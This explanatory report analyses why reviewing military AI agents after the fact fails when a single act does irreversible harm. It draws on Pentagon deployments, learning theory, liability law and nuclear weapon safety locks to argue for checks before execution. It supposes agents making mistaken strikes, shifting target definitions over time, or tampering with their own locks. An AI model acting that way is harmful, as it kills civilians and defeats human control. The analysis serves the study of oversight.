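# Irreversible single actions by AI agents in weapons and cyber operations: what can be checked before execution

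## What makes an action irreversible, and where AI agents stand in military systems

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. The United States military now uses AI for office work, intelligence analysis and drawing up options for commanders, and the damage an error does depends a great deal on the agent's job. If an agent misfiles a thousand logistics records, spare parts go to the wrong depots, units complain, a clerk spots the pattern, and staff correct both the records and the agent. If another agent fires one missile at a building full of civilians, people also notice the error, probably within minutes, but they cannot undo the harm to the people inside.

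After-the-fact oversight means reviewing what a system has done and then correcting, restricting, retraining or removing it. This works well for the filing agent. For an agent that can fire a missile or send a destructive command into a computer network, oversight depends on what people can check before the act takes effect.

### Degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible action is one whose main harm cannot be undone or compensated for afterwards. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, points to a company whose agent wiped a live production database. A company with a recent backup can rebuild such a database, so the harm is restorable, though the company loses staff time and business. Without a backup the data are gone, but the company can still pay its customers for what they lost,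 so the harm is compensable. If the database held a hospital's drug records and patients died, the harm is neither restorable nor compensable. How reversible the same command is therefore depends on the backup and on what the machine is used for, and an agent may have no information about either.

Concentrated harm comes mostly from one act rather than building up over many small ones. This property is separate from irreversibility, and the hard cases have both. An agent that slightly underestimates the danger to civilians in each of several hundred strikes does irreversible harm, but reviewers who look at the first twenty strikes might notice the error and prevent the rest. The harm from a mistaken billion-dollar payment is concentrated, but a bank can often recover the money.

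### The timeline of an action

Any action, whether a person or a machine takes it, passes through up to six points.

| Point | A missile strike | A command that wipes a network's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Called for | A person or system judges that a target needs striking | A person or system judges that the network needs disabling |
| Approved | Someone with authority accepts the strike | Someone with authority accepts the operation |
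| Committed | The missile leaves the launcher | The command goes out |
| Effective | The warhead explodes | The machines lose their data |
| Detected | Observers see what the missile hit | Administrators see machines failing |
| Answered | Rescue, inquiry, changes to the system, perhaps retaliation | Restoration from backups, changes to the system, perhaps retaliation |

The decision window is the time from when an action is called for until the last moment it would still be useful. Its length depends on circumstances, such as how soon a mobile launcher will drive off or an incoming missile will land. A check before execution, also called a gate, is a human or mechanical step that an action must pass before it can take effect. Most checks take place after an action is called for and before it is committed. They must finish within the decision window, or the side using them loses the benefit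 of acting.

The recall window is the time between "committed" and "effective", when someone can still cancel the action if a means of cancelling exists. A landmine's recall window can be very long, because the mine may lie in the ground for years before it kills anyone, but its owner has hardly any way to use that time. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, says that a landmine, once emplaced, "is difficult to control or recall".

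Under delegated authority, a commander can also give a system permission in advance to act within stated limits, without anyone approving each act. Safety then depends on the limits and on how well they fit a situation the commander had not seen when giving permission.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a similar distinction based on timing. They reserve "control" for technical and operational measures that work before or during an action, and use "oversight" for review afterwards and for governance in general. They say control needs either limits defined beforehand or a person who judges in real time. When a machine runs too fast for a person, as a fuel injector pump does, engineers program in the limits. This works for a pump because the engineers know the whole system. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing such limits becomes impossible once the context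 shifts or nothing constrains the scope of action. They add that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs some control to act through. If nobody can cancel the action after an alarm, the alarm only makes detection earlier.

### Propensity and affordance

Propensity is how likely an agent is to attempt a harmful action when it can. Affordance is what the agent can do with its access, tools and permissions. The expected harm on one occasion is *p* × *q* × *H*, where *p* is the propensity, *q* is the chance that an attempt takes effect, and *H* is the harm if it does.

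Testers can only estimate *p*, based on how the agent behaves in tests. If an agent goes through 1,000 trials without one harmful attempt, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials, at 95 percent confidence) still allows a propensity of about 3 in 1,000. That rate would be excellent for misfiled records, but over 2,000 missile releases it could mean about six harmful attempts, even assuming the agent behaves in the field as it did in the test.

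The people who build and run the system decide affordance, which sets *q* and *H*. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, expected harm cannot exceed *q* × *H*, and this bound holds even if nobody knows the agent's propensity. For example, if an agent has no path to the launcher, *q* is zero for missile strikes, however unreliable the agent is.

The list of affordances has to be complete. An agent that only recommends targets can still cause a missile launch if a person approves its recommendation, and *q* is then the chance that this person approves a bad one. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which is called automation bias. If the approver accepts nearly every recommendation, the agent can do nearly as much as one that fires by itself.

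### The three US categories of autonomy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target. In June 2026, the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the categories and matches two of them to the looser language of "loops".

A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This is roughly a human "in the loop", because a person approves each target or group before the weapon engages. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can carry out the whole engagement itself while an operator watches and can step in, which is roughly a human "on the loop". The operator can stop the weapon only if there is enough time and the link to it works. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage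 targets without further intervention by an operator". People often call this "out of the loop", although a person's decision to activate the weapon still serves as the last approval.

A weapon's category depends on both what it can do and how a military uses it. Anduril, an American arms maker, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can fly the entire mission cycle alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator still makes the final call. Just Security observes that, by this account, a drone that could be an autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one. AeroVironment's earlier Switchblade 600, a munition that circles before it attacks, could keep chasing a selected target after losing its data link, but operators steered it until the final dive. The Israeli Harpy drone could already find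 and destroy enemy radars unaided in the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

Some checks therefore exist only as policy. If a drone can already function without an operator, a change of orders is enough to remove the human check, and the drone looks the same from outside.

The wording is also open to interpretation. A "specific target group" can be one formation of enemy tanks. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against such a formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt individual tanks under the original approval. On the timeline, the approval became outdated between "committed" and "effective".

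Just Security finds that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. The Pentagon has not directly stated that it deploys no such weapons. It is also unclear how the directive would classify software agents that plan and recommend, because its definitions concern the weapon itself and these agents work at an earlier stage.

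### Frontier models on military networks

None of the drones above needs frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Those models entered the military separately, through contracts the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes in areas from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports, based on records obtained through a lawsuit, that these prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on classified networks.

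The arrangement widened on 1 May 2026. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), lists eight companies whose models may run on the department's secret and top-secret networks for "lawful operational use": OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. Anthropic is missing from the list because of a dispute over limits on how the military may use its models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers. Work on the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that handles much of the military's targeting analysis, had moved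 months earlier.

Language models in military systems mostly do analysis. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, from March 2026, describes models that sift intelligence reports for the campaign against Iran but do not fly aircraft or fire missiles. A source familiar with Anthropic's model told CBS News that people still drove the targeting process. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. Task & Purpose confirmed a sworn declaration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that the military, with the help of AI, had used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, but many teams can work in parallel, so the average does not show how much time any one approver had.

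Agents entered this work openly in June 2026, with a project called Agent Network. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", but Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Other official descriptions are looser. AI.mil, the website of the Pentagon's AI programme, describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents recommend courses of action, predictive targeting is among the first uses, and people have "supervisory roles", which does not necessarily mean that they approve each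 action before it is carried out.

Military doctrine points towards a supervisory role for humans. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting principles without publishing them. Bloomberg reporters read the document, and their account, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a chapter on the future that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, the chapter says, a human initiates them. It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

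On the unclassified side, the May release lists 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, and "hundreds of thousands of agents" deployed in five months. The release does not define an agent, and the figure probably overstates what most users have. In September an official with access told Vincent, "I can't build agents", although Pentagon staff had been training sailors to build them in July.

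Military cyber work is the least documented area. CBS News reports that an internal memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's models in cyber warfare, ballistic missile defence and nuclear weapons work, but did not show what the models did. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries Reuters reporting from May, reports that companies and public bodies were using a preview of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities, to secure their own systems. It was unclear whether the Pentagon was among them.

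The number of weapons that such software could one day direct is set to rise. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets a date of 1 October 2027 for a new four-star command to begin operating. The command would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts, but creating it requires legislation.

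### What is not publicly known

In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary asking for the full terms of the eight agreements, including their safeguards on lethal autonomous weapons. She also asked whether the department uses AI at any stage of target selection, how it validates AI-generated targeting information, and whether it deploys AI in any military context without human control. Little of this information was public at the time. Some documents have since come out. By September Biddle had more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, including one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. Outsiders may be unable to establish what part AI played even in a single strike. CBS News, for example, could not verify whether Anthropic's model had any role in the strike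 that hit a girls' school in Iran on 28 February.

It is not publicly known whether any frontier model can release a weapon itself. Officials have said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That describes the agents' behaviour but not their affordances, meaning what they could do with the tools and permissions they hold. The department may not fully know this either. One defence intelligence security official, who does not work directly on Agent Network, told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

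## Why catching misbehaviour afterwards fails when one act does the harm

Catching misbehaviour afterwards limits repeats, because people can remove or restrict an agent once they know what it did. Engineers can also learn from the record of the error what to fix in that agent and others like it. The prospect of discovery may also make someone more careful beforehand.

Removing an agent or correcting its errors after the fact only helps with later acts. After a mistaken missile strike, removing the agent prevents a second one, and engineers may learn why it misidentified the building, but neither helps the people inside. If one act does most of the harm at stake, removal and correction can prevent little of it. Deterrence could still help, because a threat can prevent the first act, but only if someone responds to it.

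### When continual correction is enough

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a condition under which continual correction is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Such a system may behave badly for a while when it meets an unfamiliar situation, but the developers retrain it on what happened and it adapts. Each bad decision does little harm, so the total harm done while it adapts is also small.

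In the formal version, ρ is the largest difference any one decision can make to the outcome, assuming the system behaves well from then on, and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can deploy one trained on the latest data. Over *T* decisions, Christiano aims to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what its users want, to the order of ρ*k*√*T*. The average loss per decision is then of the order of ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks as *T* grows. The bound is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage the system can do before a retrained one replaces it, is small compared with everything at stake.

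Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 supply requests a day and its developers retrain it weekly, so that *k* is 70,000. If the worst possible error on one request costs $10, ρ*k* is $700,000, which a large organisation can absorb. Daily retraining would cut it to $100,000. Faster retraining cannot reduce the possible harm enough for an agent that can release a missile, because *k* cannot fall below one decision and ρ alone includes the lives of everyone in the building.

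Christiano used the low-stakes assumption to separate the problem of finding a good enough training objective from the problem of preventing catastrophes, so that he could work on the first. He did not claim that the world is low-stakes. He also liked that the assumption is about the system's surroundings rather than the system itself. Whether an agent's stakes are low therefore depends largely on what its surroundings let it do. A model that is low-stakes in a filing office can be high-stakes when it has access to a weapons launcher.

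Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that all mistakes are recoverable, and they learn essentially by trying every possible behaviour, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* instead considers a learner that can make irreparable mistakes but may ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances in all the rounds. A learner that is 99.99 percent safe in each of 10,000 rounds therefore has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through all of them, despite its excellent average.

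Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor for help constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. An exception is when the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were recoverable. The algorithm can then ask less and less often while the gap between its performance and the mentor's also approaches zero. Learning is therefore possible even when mistakes are irreparable, but the algorithm has to get help before it acts. In practice, the mentor would have to answer within the decision window.

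*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same kind of model and sets out a stricter standard for irreparable mistakes. Ordinary online learning allows the total shortfall to keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If mistakes are irreparable, the total has to approach zero as the planned period gets longer. Christiano's bound meets only the ordinary standard. With a hundred times as many decisions, √*T* is ten times as large, so the bound allows a tenth of the average shortfall but ten times the total. That is a good result for misfiled records, but for missile strikes it could mean ten times as many wrongly struck buildings.

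### How much harm removal prevents

A simple calculation shows when removing an agent after a harmful act helps. Suppose the agent takes up to *N* actions, and each is harmful with probability *p*. Reviewers catch each harmful act with probability *q* and then remove the agent. (In the earlier formula for expected harm, *q* was the chance that an attempt takes effect. Here every harmful act takes effect unless a prior check stops it.) The agent survives each action with probability 1 − *pq*, so the chance that it is still working when it reaches action number *t* is (1 − *pq*)^(*t* − 1). Multiplying this by *p* and adding up over all *N* actions gives:

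expected harmful acts = (1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*) / *q*

The table below covers 10,000 actions. It compares reviewers who catch 90 percent of harmful acts after the fact with a check that stops 90 percent of them before execution. In the second case, the agent stays in service even after the check stops it.

| | Expected harmful acts, *p* = 0.001 | Expected harmful acts, *p* = 0.00001 | Chance of at least one, *p* = 0.001 | Chance of at least one, *p* = 0.00001 |
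|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 10 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| Review, then removal | 1.1 | 0.096 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| Prior check | 1 | 0.01 | 63% | 1% |

With *p* = 0.001, an agent without oversight would do about ten harmful acts. Reviewers usually catch the first one, and if they miss it, they usually catch the second, so most of the ten never happen. Review then prevents almost as many harmful acts as the prior check does.

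With *p* = 0.00001, the agent will probably do no harm at all. If it does any, it will probably commit only one harmful act, so removing it afterwards would probably prevent no further harm. Review therefore cuts the expected number of harmful acts only from 0.1 to about 0.096, while the prior check cuts it to 0.01. Better reviewers would hardly change this, because even perfect review cannot prevent the first harmful act. If reviewers caught every harmful act, *q* would be 1 and the formula would become 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is exactly the chance that the agent commits at least one.

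Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards prevents the smallest share of the harm when the agent is highly reliable, and a military is most likely to trust highly reliable agents with weapons. Testing cannot easily establish such reliability, because it would take about 300,000 trials without a harmful attempt to support the claim that an agent attempts harm in no more than 1 in 100,000 trials.

Even with the prior check, an agent with 10,000 opportunities has a 63 percent chance of committing at least one harmful act when *p* is 0.001. Removing the agent the first time the check stops it lowers this to 10 percent, because the check then has to catch only the first attempt. Capping the number of irreversible actions an agent may take would also help, by lowering *N*. The 90 percent catch rate is also an assumption, and human approvers may do much worse.

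The calculation treats harmful acts as independent. Real faults often cluster, because an agent that misreads one building will also misread the next one of the same kind. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an agent has a hidden fault that gives it a *p* of 0.001, and that it otherwise does no harm. The expected number of harmful acts without oversight is still 0.1, but review now cuts it to 0.011, almost as low as the prior check does. This is a good reason to review even very reliable agents. However, review helps little when a single act is decisive, because the chance of at least one harmful act is still 1 percent. A prior check lowers that chance to 0.63 percent, or to 0.1 percent if people also remove the agent after the first attempt that the check stops.

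### Detection and response have to fit inside the recall window

So far the reviewers have responded immediately, but always too late to undo the act they caught. Review can sometimes prevent the harm, but only if detecting the act and responding to it together take less time than the recall window, which starts when the act is committed.

If reviewers notice a wrong command after four minutes and need three more to cancel it, they can prevent the harm when the recall window is ten minutes but not when it is five. Cutting detection to one minute would solve the five-minute case. If the window is only two minutes, even instant detection is too late, because the cancellation takes three. Faster monitoring would then help only if cancellation also became faster.

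These times vary from case to case. If the reviewers are in time to prevent the harm for a share *r* of the harmful acts they catch, the expected number of acts that do harm is the earlier result multiplied by (1 − *qr*). For the reliable agent in the table, being in time for half of the acts they catch lowers the figure from 0.096 to about 0.053. Being in time for all of them lowers it to just under 0.01, which is as good as the prior check.

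Removing a faulty agent also prevents fewer repeat harms when reviewers are slow to catch it. If an agent acts once a second and reviewers need an hour to catch and stop it, it takes another 3,600 actions in that hour. With *p* = 0.001, that adds about 3.6 harmful acts to the 1.1 in the table. Several copies running in parallel would add more, since they probably share the fault and people have to stop all of them.

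An organisation that depends on an agent may also hesitate to withdraw it. The Pentagon left Anthropic over a dispute, not a malfunction, and four months after announcing its agreements with other suppliers, it was still moving the last of its classified work to them. It could presumably have switched Anthropic's models off much sooner if it had been willing to do without them. Withdrawing an agent in the middle of a military campaign could hurt the campaign, and commanders might want more evidence of a fault before doing so.

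### Whom the threat of a penalty can reach

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling the risk of accidents: liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, and safety regulation, which constrains what they may do beforehand. Shavell argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person who caused the harm could pay for it, whether that person would be sued, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, but that the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious health or environmental hazards.

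In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a party spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the party can pay no more than its assets, *y*, and faces a suit only with probability *s*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *s* × min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. For example, a company with $10 million in assets and an even chance of a suit treats a possible billion-dollar disaster as if it would do $5 million of harm. If either the assets or the chance of a suit is zero, the party takes no care.

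Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it sets the same standard for everyone. Low-risk parties then spend too much on care and high-risk parties too little. In Shavell's example, accidents do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90 percent chance of a suit, liability works better than the best uniform standard. If they have $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance, the standard works better. Using both is usually best, but once the threat of a suit is weak enough, liability adds nothing to the standard.

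An AI agent has no assets and nobody can sue it, so on this model the threat of liability gives the agent itself no reason to take care. Removal or retraining could count as a penalty, but it would deter the agent only if the agent expected it and chose its actions partly to avoid it. It is unclear how far any deployed agent does this. Deterrence is also badly suited to preventing mistakes, because an agent that takes a school for a barracks has not weighed the strike against a penalty. Penalties during training do change how an agent behaves, but they need examples of the error to correct, and when a single act does the harm, the example comes only after the harm is done.

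The threat of punishment can still influence the developers, contractors and commanders who decide which tools the agent gets, how much it is tested and whether its actions must pass a check. Much of Shavell's argument applies to them, including its pessimistic parts. He lists dam collapses and nuclear accidents among the risks that could ruin those responsible, and a destructive command sent into a power grid could belong on the same list. A commander can lose a career or go to prison, but these penalties also have a limit, however many people die. The chance of any penalty depends on tracing the harm. CBS News, as noted earlier, could not verify whether Anthropic's model had any role in the strike that hit a girls' school in Iran. If investigators often face the same difficulty, those responsible for an agent have less reason to fear punishment.

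Legal scholars have had a similar argument about civilian AI companies. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law, the law of compensation for harm, an important but subsidiary role, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Gabriel Weil disagrees because he thinks liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers now create risks of catastrophe that other people bear. For disasters too large for anyone to compensate, he wants courts to award punitive damages in near misses, smaller cases of harm that come from the same danger. But in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, he accepts that this does not work for risks that are unlikely to give such warnings. His proposal therefore leaves a gap where the first harmful act is the decisive one.

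Penalising the dangerous act, whether or not harm follows, partly closes this gap. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, describes an act that is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10 percent chance of doing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only if the harm occurs deters this person only if they have assets of at least 500. A guaranteed penalty of 100 for the act itself deters anyone with assets of at least 50. A military could punish a commander for connecting an agent to a launcher without the required check, even if nothing went wrong. This seems the most useful form of deterrence for decisive acts, but it needs a rule about checks and someone to verify that people follow it.

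Shavell's analysis also contains a case for intervening later. If an authority knows less than the actor about how dangerous an act is, it does better to wait, because the harm is itself evidence. Acting early can also be too expensive. A fence round a reservoir is a cheap way to stop polluters, but putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving would cost far too much. Both points count against checking everything an agent does, since the person approving an action may have less information about it than the agent used to propose it, and a busy agent takes a great many actions. Checking only decisive acts seems closer to the fence in cost, provided that someone can tell in advance which acts those are.

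### Visible preparation, slow effects and gradual drift

A defender of after-the-fact review might answer that decisive acts rarely come without warning. Before a strike, an agent has to gather information on the target, match a weapon to it and pass its plan along, and each step leaves a record. Reviewers reading those records could step in before the launch. Shavell considers a similar sequence, in which a person brandishes a gun and then fires it. Stopping the person after they brandish the gun still prevents the shot.

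Monitoring an agent's preparations can work when they are visible, look different from ordinary work and leave enough time to respond. But reviewers must then be able to stop the act, which makes their review an earlier check before execution. Monitoring also misses honest mistakes, because an agent that mistakes a school for a barracks prepares the strike just as it would prepare a lawful one. When harmful operations are rare, most alarms will also be false. Suppose a monitoring system flags 90 percent of harmful preparations and 1 percent of harmless ones. Over 10,000 operations with a harmful rate of 1 in 100,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.09 true ones. Reviewers would see over a thousand false alarms for each real one, and might well stop taking them seriously.

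Some decisive acts take effect slowly. If an agent schedules a destructive command for midnight and an administrator sees it in the afternoon, the administrator has plenty of time to cancel it. The timing condition already allows for such cases, and a separate check beforehand might only add work. But the delay helps only if some sign of trouble appears while people can still cancel. Asbestos, one of Shavell's examples of a hazard that can do enormous harm, often made workers ill decades after they breathed in the fibres, when nobody could undo the exposure. A command that quietly corrupts data could work in the same way if the backups are corrupt too before anyone notices. How many decisive acts are slow enough to catch therefore depends on the weapon or network.

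Christiano worries that harm spread over many small acts can be as grave as harm from one, even if no single decision has high stakes. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, he said that in his default picture of failure the world would "gradually drift off the rails" as people understood less and less of what was happening. He compared humanity to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing really happens, and cannot work out whom to hold accountable. He also said that, unless people were really careful, AI systems would be running most of the militaries that mattered, and that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes.

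The argument about decisive acts still holds, but this limits how much safety a check on those acts can provide. Suppose an agent writes intelligence summaries that each make a slightly broader class of targets seem acceptable. No summary is irreversible, so a check reserved for irreversible acts would let them all through, and by the time a strike reaches an approver, the approver may share the agent's view of what counts as a target. Only people who review the summaries over months could notice the trend, and only if they keep enough independent knowledge to recognise it. If they lose that knowledge, *q* in the formula falls towards zero and the expected number of harmful acts rises back towards *Np*, the number with no oversight.

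## The case for a check before every irreversible act

People who want a check before every irreversible act argue that someone can often review a wrongly stopped act and let it through later, but nobody can undo one that was wrongly allowed. The United States has built such checks into its nuclear weapons for more than half a century, so these weapons provide the longest record of the checks' benefits and drawbacks.

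### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the government's public handbook on nuclear weapons, requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and that it never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. The defence magazine War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never dilemma.

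The two requirements conflict. A weapon that its crew can fire within seconds of an order is also easier to fire by mistake or without an order. Storing it in pieces behind several locks makes an accidental detonation very unlikely, but an enemy might destroy it before anyone assembles it. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. They describe the American command system as a continuing series of compromises among the three.

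One danger is that someone with access to a weapon uses it without an order. Under the two-person rule, at least two vetted people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. Launch crews work on a similar principle; the Titan II missile, for example, would launch only if the crew turned two keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) describes the rule as dividing the ability to launch among several people, while the authority to order a launch is held at a much higher level.

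Coded locks, which the military calls permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The troops guarding a weapon do not need its code, so someone who seizes the weapon cannot simply use it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists these locks among the measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A lock that only delays a thief is still useful if guards can recover the weapon in the meantime.

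### Locks independent of the request

Accidents needed a different solution, because requiring a code or a second person does not stop a fire or lightning strike from setting off a weapon. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. In 1964, a bomber caught fire after an accident on an icy runway, and its five weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968 scattered radioactive material. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. But the runway fire showed that engineers could not make a weapon safe by listing the accidents it might suffer.

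On 14 March 1968, Carl Walske, chair of the committee linking the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. The limits became known as the Walske criteria, and the current handbook still uses the same numbers.

Conventional munitions have a similar standard for their fuzes, the devices that keep a warhead safe until the right moment and then set it off. Fuzes from the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism and were prone to going off unintentionally, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a briefing from the US Army's fuze division. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* set limits for each phase of a fuze's life. Revision F replaced it in 2017, and Redington's briefing gives the same limits.

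| Standard | Phase | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| Walske criteria | Normal storage and operations, before the signal that begins arming | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime |
| Walske criteria | An accident, before the same signal | 1 in a million per accident |
| MIL-STD-1316 | Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in a million for arming or exploding |
| MIL-STD-1316 | Before the munition leaves its launch tube | 1 in 10,000 for arming, 1 in a million for exploding |
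| MIL-STD-1316 | From then until it is a safe distance away | 1 in 1,000 for arming, as low as practical for exploding |

Engineers could not show by testing that a single lock had no more than a one in a million chance of opening wrongly. By the statistical bound used earlier, that would take about three million tests without a failure, and Wolfgang notes that the laboratories would need far more parts than they would ever build for the weapons themselves. The engineers instead put two locks in series, each with no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening wrongly, a figure that about 3,000 tests without a failure can support for each lock. If the locks fail independently, the chance that both open wrongly is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. In normal conditions, a third barrier of the same quality brings this to one in a billion.

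The locks in a modern American warhead, called stronglinks, sit in a barrier that keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for a detonation. One lock opens only when it receives a complex pattern of pulses that signals human intent. The weapon cannot store this pattern, so a person has to enter it, and a wrong pattern makes the lock seize. Another lock opens when sensors detect the motion expected of a weapon on its way to a target. A severe fire could eventually destroy both locks, so the warhead also has a weaklink, a part it needs to detonate, which fails at a much lower temperature and disables the weapon before the locks give way.

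The multiplication is valid only if the locks are independent. If some common cause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening both, a wrong opening is about a hundred times more likely than the design figure, even though each lock still passes its own tests. The Department of Defense therefore requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, released by conditions in different environments. At least one feature must depend on something that happens after the munition starts to move. Army guidance in a briefing published by the NDIA, a defence industry association, counts two features as independent only if the failure or subversion of one does not affect the other. It does not count velocity and acceleration as different environments.

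Redington's briefing also shows how to deal with a part too complicated to analyse. Engineers calculating the chance that a fuze goes off too early may assume that its software trigger fails every time, provided that a separate lock meets the standard by itself. This approach suits AI agents well because it relies only on the earlier bound *q* × *H*, which holds whatever the agent's propensity. Nobody has to establish whether the agent is trustworthy if the lock keeps *q*, the chance that an attempt takes effect, low enough.

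This works only if the agent cannot influence the lock. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), a briefing on the planned revision of the fuze standard, calls for designers to isolate the control of safety features from the munition's other processes. Any component they cannot isolate counts as part of the fuze and has to meet the fuze standard. By the same reasoning, an agent that can change the settings of its own lock would itself have to meet the one-in-a-million standard, and nobody could test it that thoroughly. An agent that holds a stored approval could use it without asking anyone, so the approval should come from outside the agent, as the intent signal does in a warhead. A second copy of the same model is also a poor second lock, since it probably shares the first copy's faults.

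It is less clear how much confidence the nuclear record deserves. Rowan writes in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident and that nobody has launched one by mistake or without authority, though she adds that the risk can never be fully eliminated. But 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion are too few to confirm that the chance of one is as low as one in a million per accident. Even if every accident had tested a complete weapon, the record would only show that the chance is below about 9 percent. The one-in-a-million figure comes from engineering analysis, and Redington concludes that safety depends on the quality of the assumptions in that analysis.

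The figures also cover only part of what an AI agent's gate would have to do. A fuze lock detects whether a launch has taken place, not whether the crew aimed at the right target. To stop an agent's mistaken strikes, a person or system would also have to tell a barracks from a school, and no engineering standard guarantees an error rate of one in a million for that.

### Commitments to human control of nuclear weapons

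The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons as AI enters military systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026. The wording of these promises varies, and the differences could matter for AI systems that advise leaders but do not launch weapons.

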